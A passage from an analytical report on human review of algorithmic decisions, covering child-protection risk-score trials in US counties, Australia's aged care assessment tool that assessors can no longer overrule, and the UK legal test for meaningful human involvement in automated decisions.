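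De-Arteaga and colleagues suspect that experience also mattered, because Allegheny's staff had learned to read the records before there was a score. According to the consultants, though, screeners gathered the information before the launch and supervisors made the decisions, so mainly supervisors were used to deciding without the tool. About half of the screeners in the second survey had done the job for at least three years.

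The tool is ten years old, and many of the people using it have presumably never screened a report without it. Green cites research showing that skills can decline when a machine takes over part of a job. Time pressure and complicated tasks make people rely on automation. Having to answer to others for a decision makes them more careful. A Douglas team with 12 minutes for each report is in a better position than one person working through a queue.

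The type of mistake matters at least as much as the type of reviewer. Allegheny's screeners were correcting scores based on wrong facts, and they could see the right ones. But a prediction can also be wrong when all the facts behind it are correct. Of 100 Douglas children with a score of 20, about 65 will not go into placement, and the glitch studies give no evidence that a screener could pick out which ones.

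## Do families fare better when a person decides with a score?

A practitioner can notice that a score is wrong and still make a bad decision about the child. To learn whether scores help families, researchers have to follow the children afterwards and compare them with similar children. Three randomised trials in American counties have done this or tried to, by giving some staff a score and leaving others to decide without one. No trial has let the software decide by itself. Researchers have only simulated this, by working out which past cases a tool would have sent for investigation.

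### The Colorado trial

*Better Together?* reports a trial that Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills ran in one of Colorado's largest counties from November 2020 to March 2022. It covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports. Teams of about five staff met each weekday morning to review new reports, and a computer randomly assigned each household to one of two groups. For one group, the team could look up the score after somebody had read the allegation aloud, while the screen showed no score for the other. A household stayed in its group if someone reported it again.

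An agency's own records are a poor measure of success because its decisions affect what they contain, so the researchers used statewide hospital records. They combined counts of six kinds of visit associated with maltreatment into one index of harm. These included visits for injuries, exposure to drugs or alcohol, and emergencies that ordinary care might have prevented.

Children did somewhat better when the team could see a score. They averaged 0.13 injury admissions, 21% fewer than the 0.17 in the other group. Their harm index was also lower, by 0.05 standard deviations (a measure of how widely children's results vary). That is about a ninth of the difference between children who went into foster care during the trial and those who did not.

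The size of the benefit is uncertain. If the score had no effect, chance would still produce a difference in injuries this large about 7% of the time, and the margin of error runs from 43% fewer admissions to 2% more. An earlier abstract, in the American Economic Association's *Decision-Making in Child Protective Services* (2024), reported a 32% fall in injury hospitalisations. The evidence for the index is slightly stronger (p = 0.046), but the researchers listed the six kinds of visit in their advance plan without specifying how to combine them. All six became less common, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

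Much of the improvement was among the children who suffered most. The share of children in the worst 1% for harm fell from 1.5% to about 0.6%, or roughly 20 fewer children, although the researchers had not planned that test in advance.

Teams that saw a score investigated about 30% of reports, as before, but seem to have chosen better. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had seen a score, and on 6% when it had not. The investigators did not see the scores, so the difference probably came from which children the teams had picked.

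It is less clear why the score helped teams choose. Teams that had a score mentioned custody, siblings and recent changes slightly more often in their notes. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved staff some of the work of piecing together a family's history, leaving them more attention for the new allegation. The score helped almost entirely in complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty or the team talked for 15 minutes or more, and made no measurable difference in simpler ones.

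### High and low scores in Colorado

Teams investigated high-scoring children no more often with the score than without it, but they chose differently which of those children to investigate. Without the score, children who would have scored 20 but whose reports the team closed later suffered harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above the average. With the score, harm to children in this group was 0.1 standard deviations above the average.

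This is some evidence that practitioners can tell which high-scoring children need a visit. The studies of Allegheny's software fault could not show this. The group of children was small, and the difference is not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). But if the difference is real, a rule forcing staff to investigate every child who scored 20 would have gained little, because the children they did not investigate were faring about as well as the average child in the trial.

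Serious harm was rare among low-scoring children, so the trial could not show whether the score made it safer to close their reports. The clearest change among lower-risk children was a smaller racial gap in investigations. Teams without the score were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-average risk than other children with similar risk, while teams with the score investigated both groups at about the same rate.

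The researchers found no rise in harm among the low-scoring Black children whom teams now left alone. However, the trial included only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23, so the trial could easily have missed a real rise.

The 2024 abstract had reported that teams with the score investigated low-risk children more and high-risk children less. This pattern disappeared after Grimon and Mills removed 544 children whose reports had gone to an overflow group that did not use the tool.

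### The trials in Northampton and Douglas

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, Pennsylvania. The trial gave supervisors a risk score alongside the usual records when they decided which cases needed closer scrutiny. Children with the highest predicted risk received more services and went into foster care more often, while little changed for children with lower scores. The score also reduced later reports of maltreatment.

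The results may differ from Colorado's because the decisions were of a different kind. The Colorado teams had to judge whether an allegation justified an investigation under state law, and a long family history cannot justify one by itself. A supervisor choosing what to examine more closely has more freedom to act on a score.

Fewer later reports are a weaker sign of safety than fewer injuries. A child in foster care no longer lives in the home that a neighbour or teacher might report, so extra placements could reduce reports even if they did not help the children. The extra placements, the extra services or both may explain the drop. In Colorado, where placements did not measurably change, injuries fell but the number of new reports hardly did. Police made 12.5% fewer reports about children in the score group and school staff made 7.6% more, but either difference could be due to chance.

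The trial in Douglas County, by Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman, provides little evidence about how families fared. It began in February 2019 and was designed to last a year, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid*. The county randomised teams by day rather than randomising families, so one team might discuss a family's first report without a score and another might discuss its second report with one. Most reports concern families who have been reported before, so the families discussed with a score and those discussed without one overlapped heavily.

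*Better Together?* reports that discussions in the Douglas trial were slightly shorter and investigation rates changed somewhat, but that the trial had too little statistical power to detect later effects on children. It also mentions disruption from Covid-19. Eiermann and colleagues, who include all three of the trial's researchers, call the tool's impact "unexpectedly modest". Teams with a score investigated the highest-scoring reports slightly more often than teams without one, and closed the lowest-scoring reports at least as often.

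None of the three trials found a clear effect on children with the lowest risk scores. In the western county where staff saw scores only in the morning, they investigated fewer low-risk families when they had a score, but that study measured decisions, not children's health.

### Racial gaps in Allegheny County

Allegheny introduced its tool for every general referral at once, so nobody could run a trial. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, compared referrals from before and after the launch instead, using 79,725 of them from January 2010 to September 2019. About half named at least one Black child. The researchers calculated how much more often staff investigated those referrals than referrals about white children, and then how that gap changed:

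change in gap = (Black rate − white rate, after) − (Black rate − white rate, before)

The subtraction removes the effect of anything that changed both rates equally, such as a busy year, but not the effect of something that touched only one group, such as a separate effort in the same months to reduce racial disparities.

The gap between the Black and white rates was 10.9 percentage points before the tool and 3.3 points smaller afterwards. The Black rate fell by about four points, and the white rate barely changed. Among referrals with similar allegations and the same score, the gap started at 6.4 points and shrank by 3.1.

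The gap shrank most at scores of 18 to 20, by 6 points from about 9, which the researchers attribute to the high-risk protocol. Staff investigated more of these high-scoring referrals after the launch, and the results suggest that the added cases disproportionately involved white families at high risk of a removal. The gap at these scores probably narrowed partly because staff had previously overlooked white children in danger.

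The gap in removals from home within three months also shrank, by 1.9 points from 3.7. The researchers checked this against abuse reports, where the score plays no part, to account for other changes over the same years. This gave an estimate of 1.7 points, with a wider margin of error that just includes zero.

A smaller gap is no benefit if decisions get worse, so the researchers also counted two kinds of apparent mistake. The table shows the number of each kind per 10,000 general referrals, converted from the rates in the study.

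| Outcome within six months | Before the tool | After the tool |
|---|---|---|
| White children: report closed, then a removal | 150 | 117 |
| Black children: report closed, then a removal | 302 | 270 |
| White children: investigated, no removal | 3,703 | 3,558 |
| Black children: investigated, no removal | 4,282 | 4,120 |

Both kinds of mistake became less common for both groups, but at different scores. At high scores, fewer closed reports were followed by a removal, but more investigations ended without one. At low and medium scores, fewer investigations ended without a removal, and closed reports were about as likely as before to be followed by one.

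Automatic closure accounts for little of that improvement at lower scores, because the low-risk default existed for only the last eleven months of the data and covered few referrals.

Like other agency data, these counts leave out children whose suffering goes unnoticed. They also count an investigation as a mistake if it led to help but not a removal. Mistakes fell at every level of risk under a second definition, which counted an investigation as a mistake if it substantiated no allegation.

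Two of the three researchers disclose that they built the Allegheny tool and still work with the county. An independent evaluation of the tool's first version, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019), gives their findings some support. Rittenhouse and colleagues read its results as suggesting that decisions to investigate became more accurate, particularly for white children.

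### The conflicting result

Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova studied the same county and the same tool but found that the launch left the racial gap unchanged at nine points.

The Fogliato and Rittenhouse studies counted different sets of referrals. Staff investigated roughly 60% of the reports in Fogliato's data and 44% of those in Rittenhouse's. Fogliato and co-authors also covered only the tool's early period, when the software showed many wrong scores.

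The early period is not a full explanation, though. In Rittenhouse and colleagues' yearly figures, the overall gap fell sharply when the tool was introduced and then partly widened again, and only the reduction among high-scoring reports lasted. An early study should therefore have had a good chance of detecting the overall fall.

Chance may account for much of the disagreement. Given its margin of error, the 3.3-point reduction could be anywhere from about two points to five. Fogliato and co-authors had about 23,600 referrals, and if half of them involved a Black child, their estimate would have a margin of roughly two and a half points either way. A true reduction of a little over two points would fit both studies. Neither study suggests that the gap widened, and Baron and co-authors found no evidence that it did in Northampton.

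### What if the score decided alone?

In Fogliato and co-authors' simulation, using Allegheny's tool alone would have widened the racial gap from nine points to 15. Cheng and colleagues (2022) also compared the county's actual decisions with a hypothetical system with no human input. Rittenhouse and colleagues dismiss that comparison as "purely theoretical", because the county never meant the tool to work without staff.

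That is a fair defence of the county's intentions, but if a supervisor approves defaults without reading the reports, the arrangement is close to the one in the simulation.

The Colorado researchers also tried to estimate what would happen to children's health if the software decided alone. They could not test this in the field because state law requires an investigation of some allegations whatever the score, and forbids one where the score is the only evidence. So they took the children whose teams had no score, ranked them by risk, and assumed the software would have selected the riskiest 30% for investigation, the same share as the staff did.

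When the staff and the software agreed about a child, the researchers could take the outcome from the hospital records. When only the staff would have chosen a visit, the researchers assumed that losing it would have done no harm, which favours the software. When only the software would have recommended a visit, they tried a range of possible benefits.

Even with that favourable assumption, the software alone did slightly worse than people with a score, unless each extra visit prevented an implausibly large amount of harm. *Better Together?* concludes that people with a score would outperform automation, but the difference was well within the margin of error, so the health results can't establish that. A near tie is still a respectable result for the staff, given that the assumptions favoured the software.

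The evidence about who would be investigated is firmer. If the software had decided alone, investigators would have visited significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than they did when staff decided without a score. The simulation showed no sign that the extra visits would have protected those children better than the decisions of staff who had a score.

### A field test of the high-risk default

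There is one piece of field evidence on how a default affects children. *Child Maltreatment Investigations and Family Well-being* (Rittenhouse, Simon and Lacey, 2025) compares children just above the score at which Allegheny investigates a report by default with children just below it. Families just above and just below that score should be nearly alike, so a sudden difference in their outcomes is probably due to the default.

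Children whose scores were just above the line had fewer injuries in the two months after the report and received more preventive health care. Their parents were also more likely to go to jail. The researchers attribute the health gains to the investigation itself, not to removals or jailings.

This gives supervisors a reason to be careful about closing high-scoring reports, since the visits seem to protect some children. It also seems at odds with the Colorado simulation, which suggested that compulsory investigation would help little. One possible reason for the difference is that Colorado's teams discussed every report together, while an Allegheny supervisor may spend much less time on each. Another is that the Colorado researchers judged the rule by how much harm the uninvestigated children suffered, not by how much harm an investigation would have prevented.

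The Allegheny comparison measures the effect of changing what happens when a supervisor does nothing. Supervisors could override the default on one side of the cutoff and had full discretion on the other, so the comparison does not test the software alone.

### The trial nobody has run

All three randomised trials tested adding a score to human judgment. None split a group of high-scoring or low-scoring reports so that practitioners reviewed half and the software's result stood for the rest. An agency needs this comparison to know what its reviewers contribute at the ends of the scale, but no published trial seems to include it.

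Such a trial would be very slow for low-scoring families. In the Pittsburgh hospital study, about 0.2% of children in the lower-scoring half had an abuse-related injury. If review could halve that rate, researchers would need about 23,500 children in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Allegheny's low-risk protocol covers roughly 1,900 children a year, so the county would need about 25 years to enroll enough children. Several large agencies could shorten the trial by running it together. Researchers could instead count more common kinds of harm, but they would then include many accidents.

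The existing trials leave other questions unanswered. The Colorado trial lasted 17 months, which is too short to find out whether staff lose skills after years of working with a score. Its teams also decided unanimously as a group, unlike a call screener working alone.

The skill of the staff could matter as much as the score. In another abstract from the American Economic Association session, Jason Baron and co-authors compare child protection investigators who decide whether children can stay at home. Children left at home were about 20% less likely to be maltreated later if their investigator was one standard deviation better than average. Investigators improved quickly in their first few years and then levelled off. An average result for "people with a score" may therefore hide a large difference between experienced and new reviewers.

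## What happened when Australian aged care assessors could no longer overrule the tool?

Since 1 November 2025, Australia has used software to set the funding level for everyone who applies for ongoing care under Support at Home, the national home care programme. An assessor still talks to each older person and enters the answers, which the Integrated Assessment Tool turns into a funding level. The law forbids the assessor to replace that level, however wrong it looks. No agency has run a trial that applies such a rule to half of its cases.

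It is hard to tell how this affected people's health, because assessors lost the override on the same day that a new Aged Care Act and Support at Home took effect, and no group of applicants had assessors who kept it. But the government has had to explain the change publicly, and there are some figures on what happened when people asked for a different result.

### From the conversation to the funding level

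An older person who wants help registers with My Aged Care, the government's entry point, which refers them to an assessment organisation. These organisations work under five-year contracts worth A$1.5 billion, according to *Aged care single assessment system*, a page from the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO).

The assessor then sees or phones the person. Officials told a Senate hearing that about 24% of assessments happen by phone and that assessing someone with complex needs can take up to three hours, The Medical Republic reported in *What are human assessors good for*. The assessor enters the answers into the tool, which combines 11 validated measures (scales researchers have already tested), according to Aged Care Insite's *New aged care algorithm under investigation by ombudsman*.

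Next, the assessor runs the algorithm. Fixed rules convert the answers into one of eight funding levels, called classifications. A separate algorithm assigns a priority category, which affects how soon the person gets services. If *a* stands for all the answers that the rules use, then:

level = f(*a*)
priority = g(*a*)

Assessors can write notes in the tool's free-text boxes, but officials confirmed that the algorithm does not use these notes. Two people with identical answers therefore get the same level and priority, even if the notes describe very different lives.

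Once the assessor knows the funding level, they use the notes to write a support plan, which sets out the services that would suit the person. Suppose a woman can wash and dress herself on the day of the visit, but the husband who helps her at night is about to go into hospital. If none of the tool's questions captures this, the assessor can write it down and plan around it, but the funding stays the same. Senator David Pocock asked how important the notes could be if they had no bearing on the level or priority. An official correctly replied that an assessment was "more than just a level of care or priority", but the level still limits what the plan can include.

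An assessment delegate, who has the legal power to approve care, makes the formal decision. Julia Atkinson, an assistant secretary at the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, told the hearing that the delegate checks whether the assessor filled in the tool as they were trained to. The delegate cannot change the classification either.

A delegate can send the answers back, though. The version of the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Aged Care Assessment Manual* (2026) published on 29 June added guidance on returning the tool to the assessor for amendment. This helps if the assessor recorded something wrong, such as that a man could climb stairs when he cannot, but not if every answer is right and the rules still produce too little care.

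The same version of the manual dropped what seems to have been a leftover exception. Earlier guidance told assessors to override the algorithm's outcome when they wanted to recommend that someone new to the system receive transition care, a short-term programme for people leaving hospital.

### How the override disappeared

The department began building prototypes in 2020. In 2022, Flinders University oversaw a small trial in which assessors used the tool on actors playing older people. Assessors could override the result, so the trial tested the tool as an aid to their judgement. A national live trial followed.

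In the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, well over a year before the change took effect, the government decided to remove the override. When senators asked who had made the decision, Greg Pugh, the department's first assistant secretary for access and home support, said it was "made by government".

The timing weakens part of the department's later defence. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the department cited 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25. Those assessments helped it adjust the classification algorithm, but nearly all of them must have taken place after the government decided to bar overrides.

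The Senate referred Support at Home to a committee on 4 November 2025, within days of the programme's launch, with terms of reference that also covered prices, hardship and the effect on hospitals (Parliament of Australia, *Support at Home Program*). The officials gave their evidence in Canberra on 1 April 2026 (Parliament of Australia, *Public Hearings*). Later that month, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, began to examine the tool after hundreds of complaints and concerns from assessors, families and advocacy organisations.

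### Equal treatment and limited money

Pugh told the senators that "the old system wasn't working". He said assessors had so much discretion that people with similar clinical needs got very different results depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, assessors approved about 20% to 25% of the old Home Care Packages at level four, the highest level, but as many as 60% in some parts of the country. He also said some people had received more funding than they needed, and pointed to A$4 billion in unspent money that had built up in the old programme.

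The gap in level-four approvals is good evidence of inconsistency. The percentages are not adjusted for how frail the applicants were, but frailty is unlikely to explain a gap that wide.

The unspent money is weaker evidence. Sam Rae, the minister for aged care, has described the A$4 billion as incorrectly allocated, according to Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*. Some of it may have been, but money can also go unspent because nobody is available to provide the care. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026), a submission to the Senate committee, cites a survey of retirement village residents who had trouble finding providers or said that services did not exist where they lived. They were describing the new programme, but the shortage of care workers presumably predates it.

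The government has a fuller case than officials gave at the hearing. An assessor meets only the person being assessed, not the others in the queue. If the budget is limited, as the department says it is, a higher level for one person means less money or a longer wait for somebody else. Few assessors would visit a frail person and then argue for less help than the tool had offered, so most overrides would probably raise the level. Sympathetic assessors would do this more often than strict ones, so a person's funding would again depend on which assessor visited.

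Green describes a tension between treating everyone alike and responding to each person's circumstances, and here the government chose equal treatment. But fixed rules guarantee the same result only when assessors enter the same answers. Assessors still decide what to enter, and two of them could record the same person differently, especially if one visits and the other phones. They therefore still have some of their old discretion, but they now use it when recording answers, where it is harder to see.

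The ban might even encourage assessors who think a level is too low to make the answers sound worse and run the tool again, much as staff in Allegheny County experimented with theirs. There is no evidence on how often Australian assessors do this. An override with a written reason would at least leave a record, and the department could compare offices and question those with unusual override rates. That would allow more variation than a ban does, but much less than the old system did.

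Consistency also means that a mistake in the rules affects everyone it applies to. Under the old system, a strict assessor might give someone with a rare disease too little help, while a colleague in the next town got it right. If a fixed rule gives too little weight to the disease, it will do so for every patient in the country.

### Complaints about the results

Motor neurone disease, which gradually paralyses people, may be an example. MND Australia (2026), the national organisation for people with the disease, said that its state associations were reporting inappropriate funding and priority results, and that the system was "causing real harm". Scarr's *Senate Speech* raised the case of a person with the disease who had sought more support. Scarr's account is second-hand, and MND Australia campaigns on its members' behalf, so neither source can establish how often the tool goes wrong.

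Still, the tool could plausibly go wrong with this disease. If its rules depend mainly on what a person can do on the day of the assessment, they will not account for how quickly that person is getting worse. An assessor who knows the disease can predict that somebody who walks today may need a hoist within months, but writing this in the notes cannot affect the level.

Healthed also mentions media reports of older people who got a lower funding level on reassessment than before, even though their needs had grown. The department moved existing clients into Support at Home without reassessing them, saying that reassessment would not have been practical. Their old and new levels can therefore be compared only when they seek a new assessment. A lower level alone doesn't show whether the tool underrates the person or the old level was too generous, as the government says many were.

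Another criticism concerns the way the tool combines its measures. Aged Care Insite points out that the error rates of the 11 measures compound, and says that even an expert who helped to design the system is unhappy with it. To see how compounding works, suppose each measure is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent. The chance that all 11 are right is then:

0.95¹¹ ≈ 0.57

So about 43% of people would have at least one wrong measure. The 95% is invented, and the 43% overstates the problem, because a small error in one measure will often leave the funding level unchanged and two errors can cancel out. But one wrong answer could move a person near the boundary between two levels up or down, and an assessor who noticed could fix this only if the answer itself was mistaken.

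The Inspector-General of Aged Care, an independent official who monitors the system, made a broader objection. In her submission, she accepts that the government meant the tool to deliver consistency, but argues that many features of Support at Home also work as "mechanisms for rationing access and limiting Commonwealth expenditure", and that delayed or inadequate help pushes people towards hospital and residential care. If so, some of the savings in home care will be offset by higher costs elsewhere. She attributes these effects to the programme as a whole, including its fees and waiting times, so they cannot all be blamed on the tool.

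The human rights and age discrimination commissioners came closer to supporting a practitioner's review. In the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026), they called human oversight, transparency and review essential to protecting older people. Healthed went further and urged the government to stop using the classification algorithm until the Ombudsman had finished investigating. A pause would have protected people from bad results, but the department would have needed another way to set funding levels in the meantime. The obvious option was to restore the assessors' discretion, which the department had just abolished.

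### What 24 changed decisions can show

By the time of the hearing, the department had registered about 800 requests for internal review since 1 November 2025. It had finished 181 of them and changed the decision in 24, or about 13%. More than 600 people were still waiting for an answer.

That 13% is not the tool's error rate. People who ask for a review are more likely than others to have received a wrong result, which would make the figure too high. But if reviewers must apply the same rules to the same answers, they will uphold some results that a clinician would call wrong, which would make the figure too low. The first 181 cases may also have been simpler than the rest. The requests concerned decisions by assessment organisations in general, so some may have been about eligibility rather than the funding level.

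The number of requests is an even weaker measure of error. If assessments continued at the 2024–25 rate of more than 200,000 a year, there were about 83,000 in those five months, and roughly 1% led to a request. If 13% of all requests eventually succeed, about 106 decisions will change, or one in 800 assessments.

The number of successful reviews doesn't show how often the tool is wrong. If one person in 800 wins a review, the tool could be excellent and wrong for only those people. It could also be wrong for one person in 20, if only one in 40 of them asked for a review and won. A rise in requests doesn't show the error rate either, because it could follow from worse results or from news coverage that told people they could ask.

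A count of how often assessors and delegates disagreed with the algorithm would be more useful, because they see satisfied applicants as well as unhappy ones. At the hearing, officials could not say how many times delegates had challenged the algorithm's outcome.

According to EconoTimes, the Ombudsman's report, published on 26 October 2026, found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably, but the investigation did not test whether the clinical results were correct or how often people got a wrong one. The Ombudsman also gave limited weight to the department's trials and earlier assessments, because they involved older versions of the tool and took place under the previous law. Almost a year after the launch, the government could not point to a test of the current tool under the current rules. Critics were also unable to say how many people the tool had assessed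 wrongly.

### Waiting to be asked

A review on request happens only if the person objects to the decision, and they live with the result until the reviewer finishes. A check before the decision covers everyone, including people who would never complain, and can catch a mistake before anyone goes without care.

In Australia, the delegate who checks every assessment beforehand cannot change the level. The internal reviewer can reach a different decision but sees only about one case in a hundred.

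Suppose, using invented figures, that the tool sets the level too low for 50 people in every 1,000. Delegates with the power to change the level would notice and correct 30% of these mistakes, or 15. If people had to request a review instead, and one in ten of the 50 did, a reviewer would see five cases. With more time for each case, the reviewer would correct 60% of them, or three. Reviews would correct as many mistakes as the delegates only if 25 of the 50 people asked.

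Checking results beforehand can also give some people too much support. If the same delegates wrongly raised the level for 3% of the other 950 people, about 29 people would get more than they needed. Reviewers who see only a few cases will make fewer of these mistakes, which is an advantage when money is short. Staff time is a smaller concern. According to ANAO, about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025, so any extra step would matter, but a delegate already looks at every case. Letting that delegate change a few results would add little work.

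Review on request also favours people who suspect that their level is wrong, since an older person is notified of the decision but has to ask for the review. The Ombudsman found that public information did not adequately explain how the answers produce a result. Someone who can't see which answer lowered their level will struggle to say what the assessor got wrong.

People then have to pursue a review. The Inspector-General describes complaining to the aged care regulator as an undue burden on people who are vulnerable, who have lived through trauma or institutional care, or who lack the confidence, support or capacity for a formal process. People seeking a review of an assessment face much the same obstacles. A man with dementia who lives alone may need more help than most applicants but be less able to ask for it than a woman with less serious needs whose daughter can write the letter for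 her.

In the invented example, suppose 25 of the 50 people have a relative like that, and five of them ask for a review while none of the other 25 do. All three corrections would then go to people with family support. The tool would have treated both groups identically, but the final results would depend on who had help, which is the kind of inequality the government wanted to end.

People have no reason to request a review when the tool gives them too much. A system that relies on requests will leave those mistakes in place, even though they use up limited money. A delegate who could change results before approval could in principle correct those that are too high or too low, if the department trained delegates to do so and audited their decisions.

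### Attempts to restore the power

In June 2026, the opposition's health and aged care spokesperson, Senator Anne Ruston, championed a bill to let assessors overrule the tool again (HelloCare, *Coalition vows to give aged care assessors the power*, 2026). It passed the Senate by early July, although the governing Labor party voted against it. Egan (2026) reported in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* that Rae then promised that the government would design its own form of human oversight for contested results, after consultation over the winter. The opposition replied that only legislation could guarantee a human review. The bill still had to pass the lower house, and in late October the Ombudsman still described the law as giving assessors no authority to replace a result.

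The Ombudsman also criticised the secrecy around the tool, calling it a "technological black box", and found that the department had not followed two recommendations of the Robodebt Royal Commission, which investigated an unlawful automated scheme that had demanded welfare repayments from people who did not owe them. One recommendation was that agencies explain automated decisions in plain language, offer a way to have them reviewed, and publish their rules and algorithms. The other was that a separate body monitor and audit such decisions. The department had published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October, but the Ombudsman was not yet sure that outside experts could use it to reproduce a result.

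The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let delegates override a result with their own decision when it was clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department "noted" the recommendation without accepting it, and pointed to a narrower escalation process for complex cases. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027.

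The two proposals could help different people. The Ombudsman's test depends on whether the result is wrong for the person, while a test of exceptional circumstances depends on how unusual the case is. Somebody with motor neurone disease might pass both. A widow with arthritis and poor balance, whose level is two steps too low, might pass only the Ombudsman's test because her case is not unusual, though much will depend on how the government defines "exceptional". The department has blamed assessors for wrong results, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*, and it might also say that the answers in her assessment need correcting.

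The Senate committee was due to report on 24 November 2026. The government has announced an independent review of how the tool sets funding levels and priorities, and expects to publish the findings in the first half of 2027. To measure the tool's error rate, which the Ombudsman did not determine, the reviewers would need experienced clinicians to assess a sample of applicants, including people who never complained, without seeing the tool's results.

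## What makes a human check more than a signature?

Under British data protection law, a decision counts as solely automated if no person meaningfully takes part in it. That would include a decision where an official approves a care assessment but cannot change the funding level, as in Australia, and one where a manager could change the level but approves whatever is on the screen. The person affected then gains rights that they would not have if somebody had really considered their case.

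### The British test

Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025) replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law, with Articles 22A to 22D, which took full effect on 5 February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, as a child protection risk score does.

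The Act does not define "meaningful". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the data protection regulator, interpreted the term in draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) in March 2026. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the person involved should have the authority to change the outcome, understand the system's limits and take account of the facts behind the decision. They should do this in every case, before the decision takes effect. Spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions remain automated. Designing the software or entering the data does not count as involvement.

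A supervisor who can override a default but never considers doing so probably fails the test as well. The same Act sets a weaker test for the intelligence services, whose decisions are "entirely" automated only if the process gives nobody an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the result. Parliament could have used those words for councils if it had meant an unused opportunity to be enough.

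The ICO's findings on recruitment show how it would apply the test. *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most employers believed their hiring tools only supported decisions. In practice, managers concentrated on the candidates with the highest scores and were unlikely to review those with the lowest. One case study describes a manager who was trained to review every candidate, whether marked green, amber or red, but only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button.

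The test therefore applies to each decision, not to the office as a whole. A council could review its high-scoring reports thoroughly and still close the low-scoring ones automatically. Councils may be as mistaken about this as the employers were. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London councils by the law firm Shoosmiths, says that in 2023 the ICO had no concerns about councils' use of algorithms for benefits and housing, largely because it detected no decisions made without human involvement.

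The guidance may still change. The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on 29 May, and a new body, the Information Commission, took over its functions on 30 September (DCMS, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*, 2026). In November, the regulator's report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still listed its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. That guidance will inform a statutory code of practice (ICO, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, 2026), which courts will have to take into account in relevant cases (Arnold & Porter, *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice*, 2026). With Parliament's approval, ministers can also make regulations under Article 22D that declare whether a particular kind of case has meaningful human involvement.

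### What people can demand when software decides alone

If a significant decision is solely automated, Article 22C requires the agency to tell the person about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

The information an agency gives a person has to be about their own case. Under the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), the agency should explain which factors contributed to the result, whether it used profiling and whether another organisation's data influenced it. A mother who learned that her adult brother's record had raised her family's score could use her right to make representations to point out that he moved out years ago.

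Human intervention means that somebody who can change the decision reviews it after it is made. Shoosmiths asked whether an agency could satisfy the right to human intervention by correcting the inputs and running the software again. The ICO draft suggests it could not, because the reviewer should have discretion and consider any new evidence the person provides. The agency must act on a request within a month, or within three months if the case is complex, which is a long wait for somebody who cannot get out of bed without help.

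Social care decisions often face a stricter rule because they tend to use special category data, which includes information about health and ethnicity. Article 22B forbids solely automated decisions that use such data, with two exceptions. The first applies when the person has given explicit consent to the use of all the data involved. The second applies when there is a substantial public interest and either the law requires or authorises the decision or a contract makes it necessary.

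The old Article 22 restricted solely automated decisions whatever data they used. The legal charity Public Law Project warned Parliament that the reform would remove people's right to avoid such decisions except where they involve special category data. Councils have therefore lost a reason to involve a person in some routine decisions. They mostly still have that reason when deciding on an older person's home care, because those decisions can hardly avoid using special category data about health.

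Children have some extra protection. Under a recital to the UK GDPR, they should not be subject to solely automated decisions of this kind. The recital guides interpretation but is not binding. Shoosmiths advises councils to treat any such decision as an exception that they must justify by the child's best interests.

### Is closing a report a significant decision?

Articles 22B and 22C protect people at the bottom of the scale only if the decisions about them are "significant", meaning that they have a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. Refusing care to an adult who applies for it clearly qualifies, because the ICO draft counts refusing access to a public service as a legal effect.

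A closed report about a child is a harder case, and the draft doesn't mention it. The child has not applied for anything and has the same legal rights after the closure as before, so a council could argue that the decision had no effect.

*What is ADM?* (ICO, 2026) gives the example of hospital software that sorts incoming patients by urgency. The sorting counts as automated decision-making if no one is meaningfully involved. This includes patients the software puts at the back of the queue as well as those at the front, and a patient at the back may come to harm because nobody looked at them soon enough. A child may be harmed in the same way if social care software closes a report about them.

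The ICO also advises organisations to apply the safeguards to everyone when a decision matters greatly to some people and hardly at all to others, unless they are confident that they can tell the two groups apart. An agency cannot tell which of the children with closed reports are unsafe, so on this advice it should treat every closure as significant.

A council might argue instead that its managers made the decision when they chose to close every report with a score of 12 or less, and that the software only carried it out. Under the draft, a system makes no decision if it only applies a rule set by a person, such as a shop's list of accepted payment cards. The argument is weak for a predictive model, because the score is itself an evaluation of the family. It is stronger for a rules-based tool, although under the draft, software does make a decision when it uses profiling to evaluate someone's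 entitlement to a benefit.

Even if a closure counts, the safeguards would help the child as little as an appeal would. A seven-year-old is unlikely to contest a risk score, and a letter to the parents could alert whoever is hurting the child.

### The rights that a real review removes

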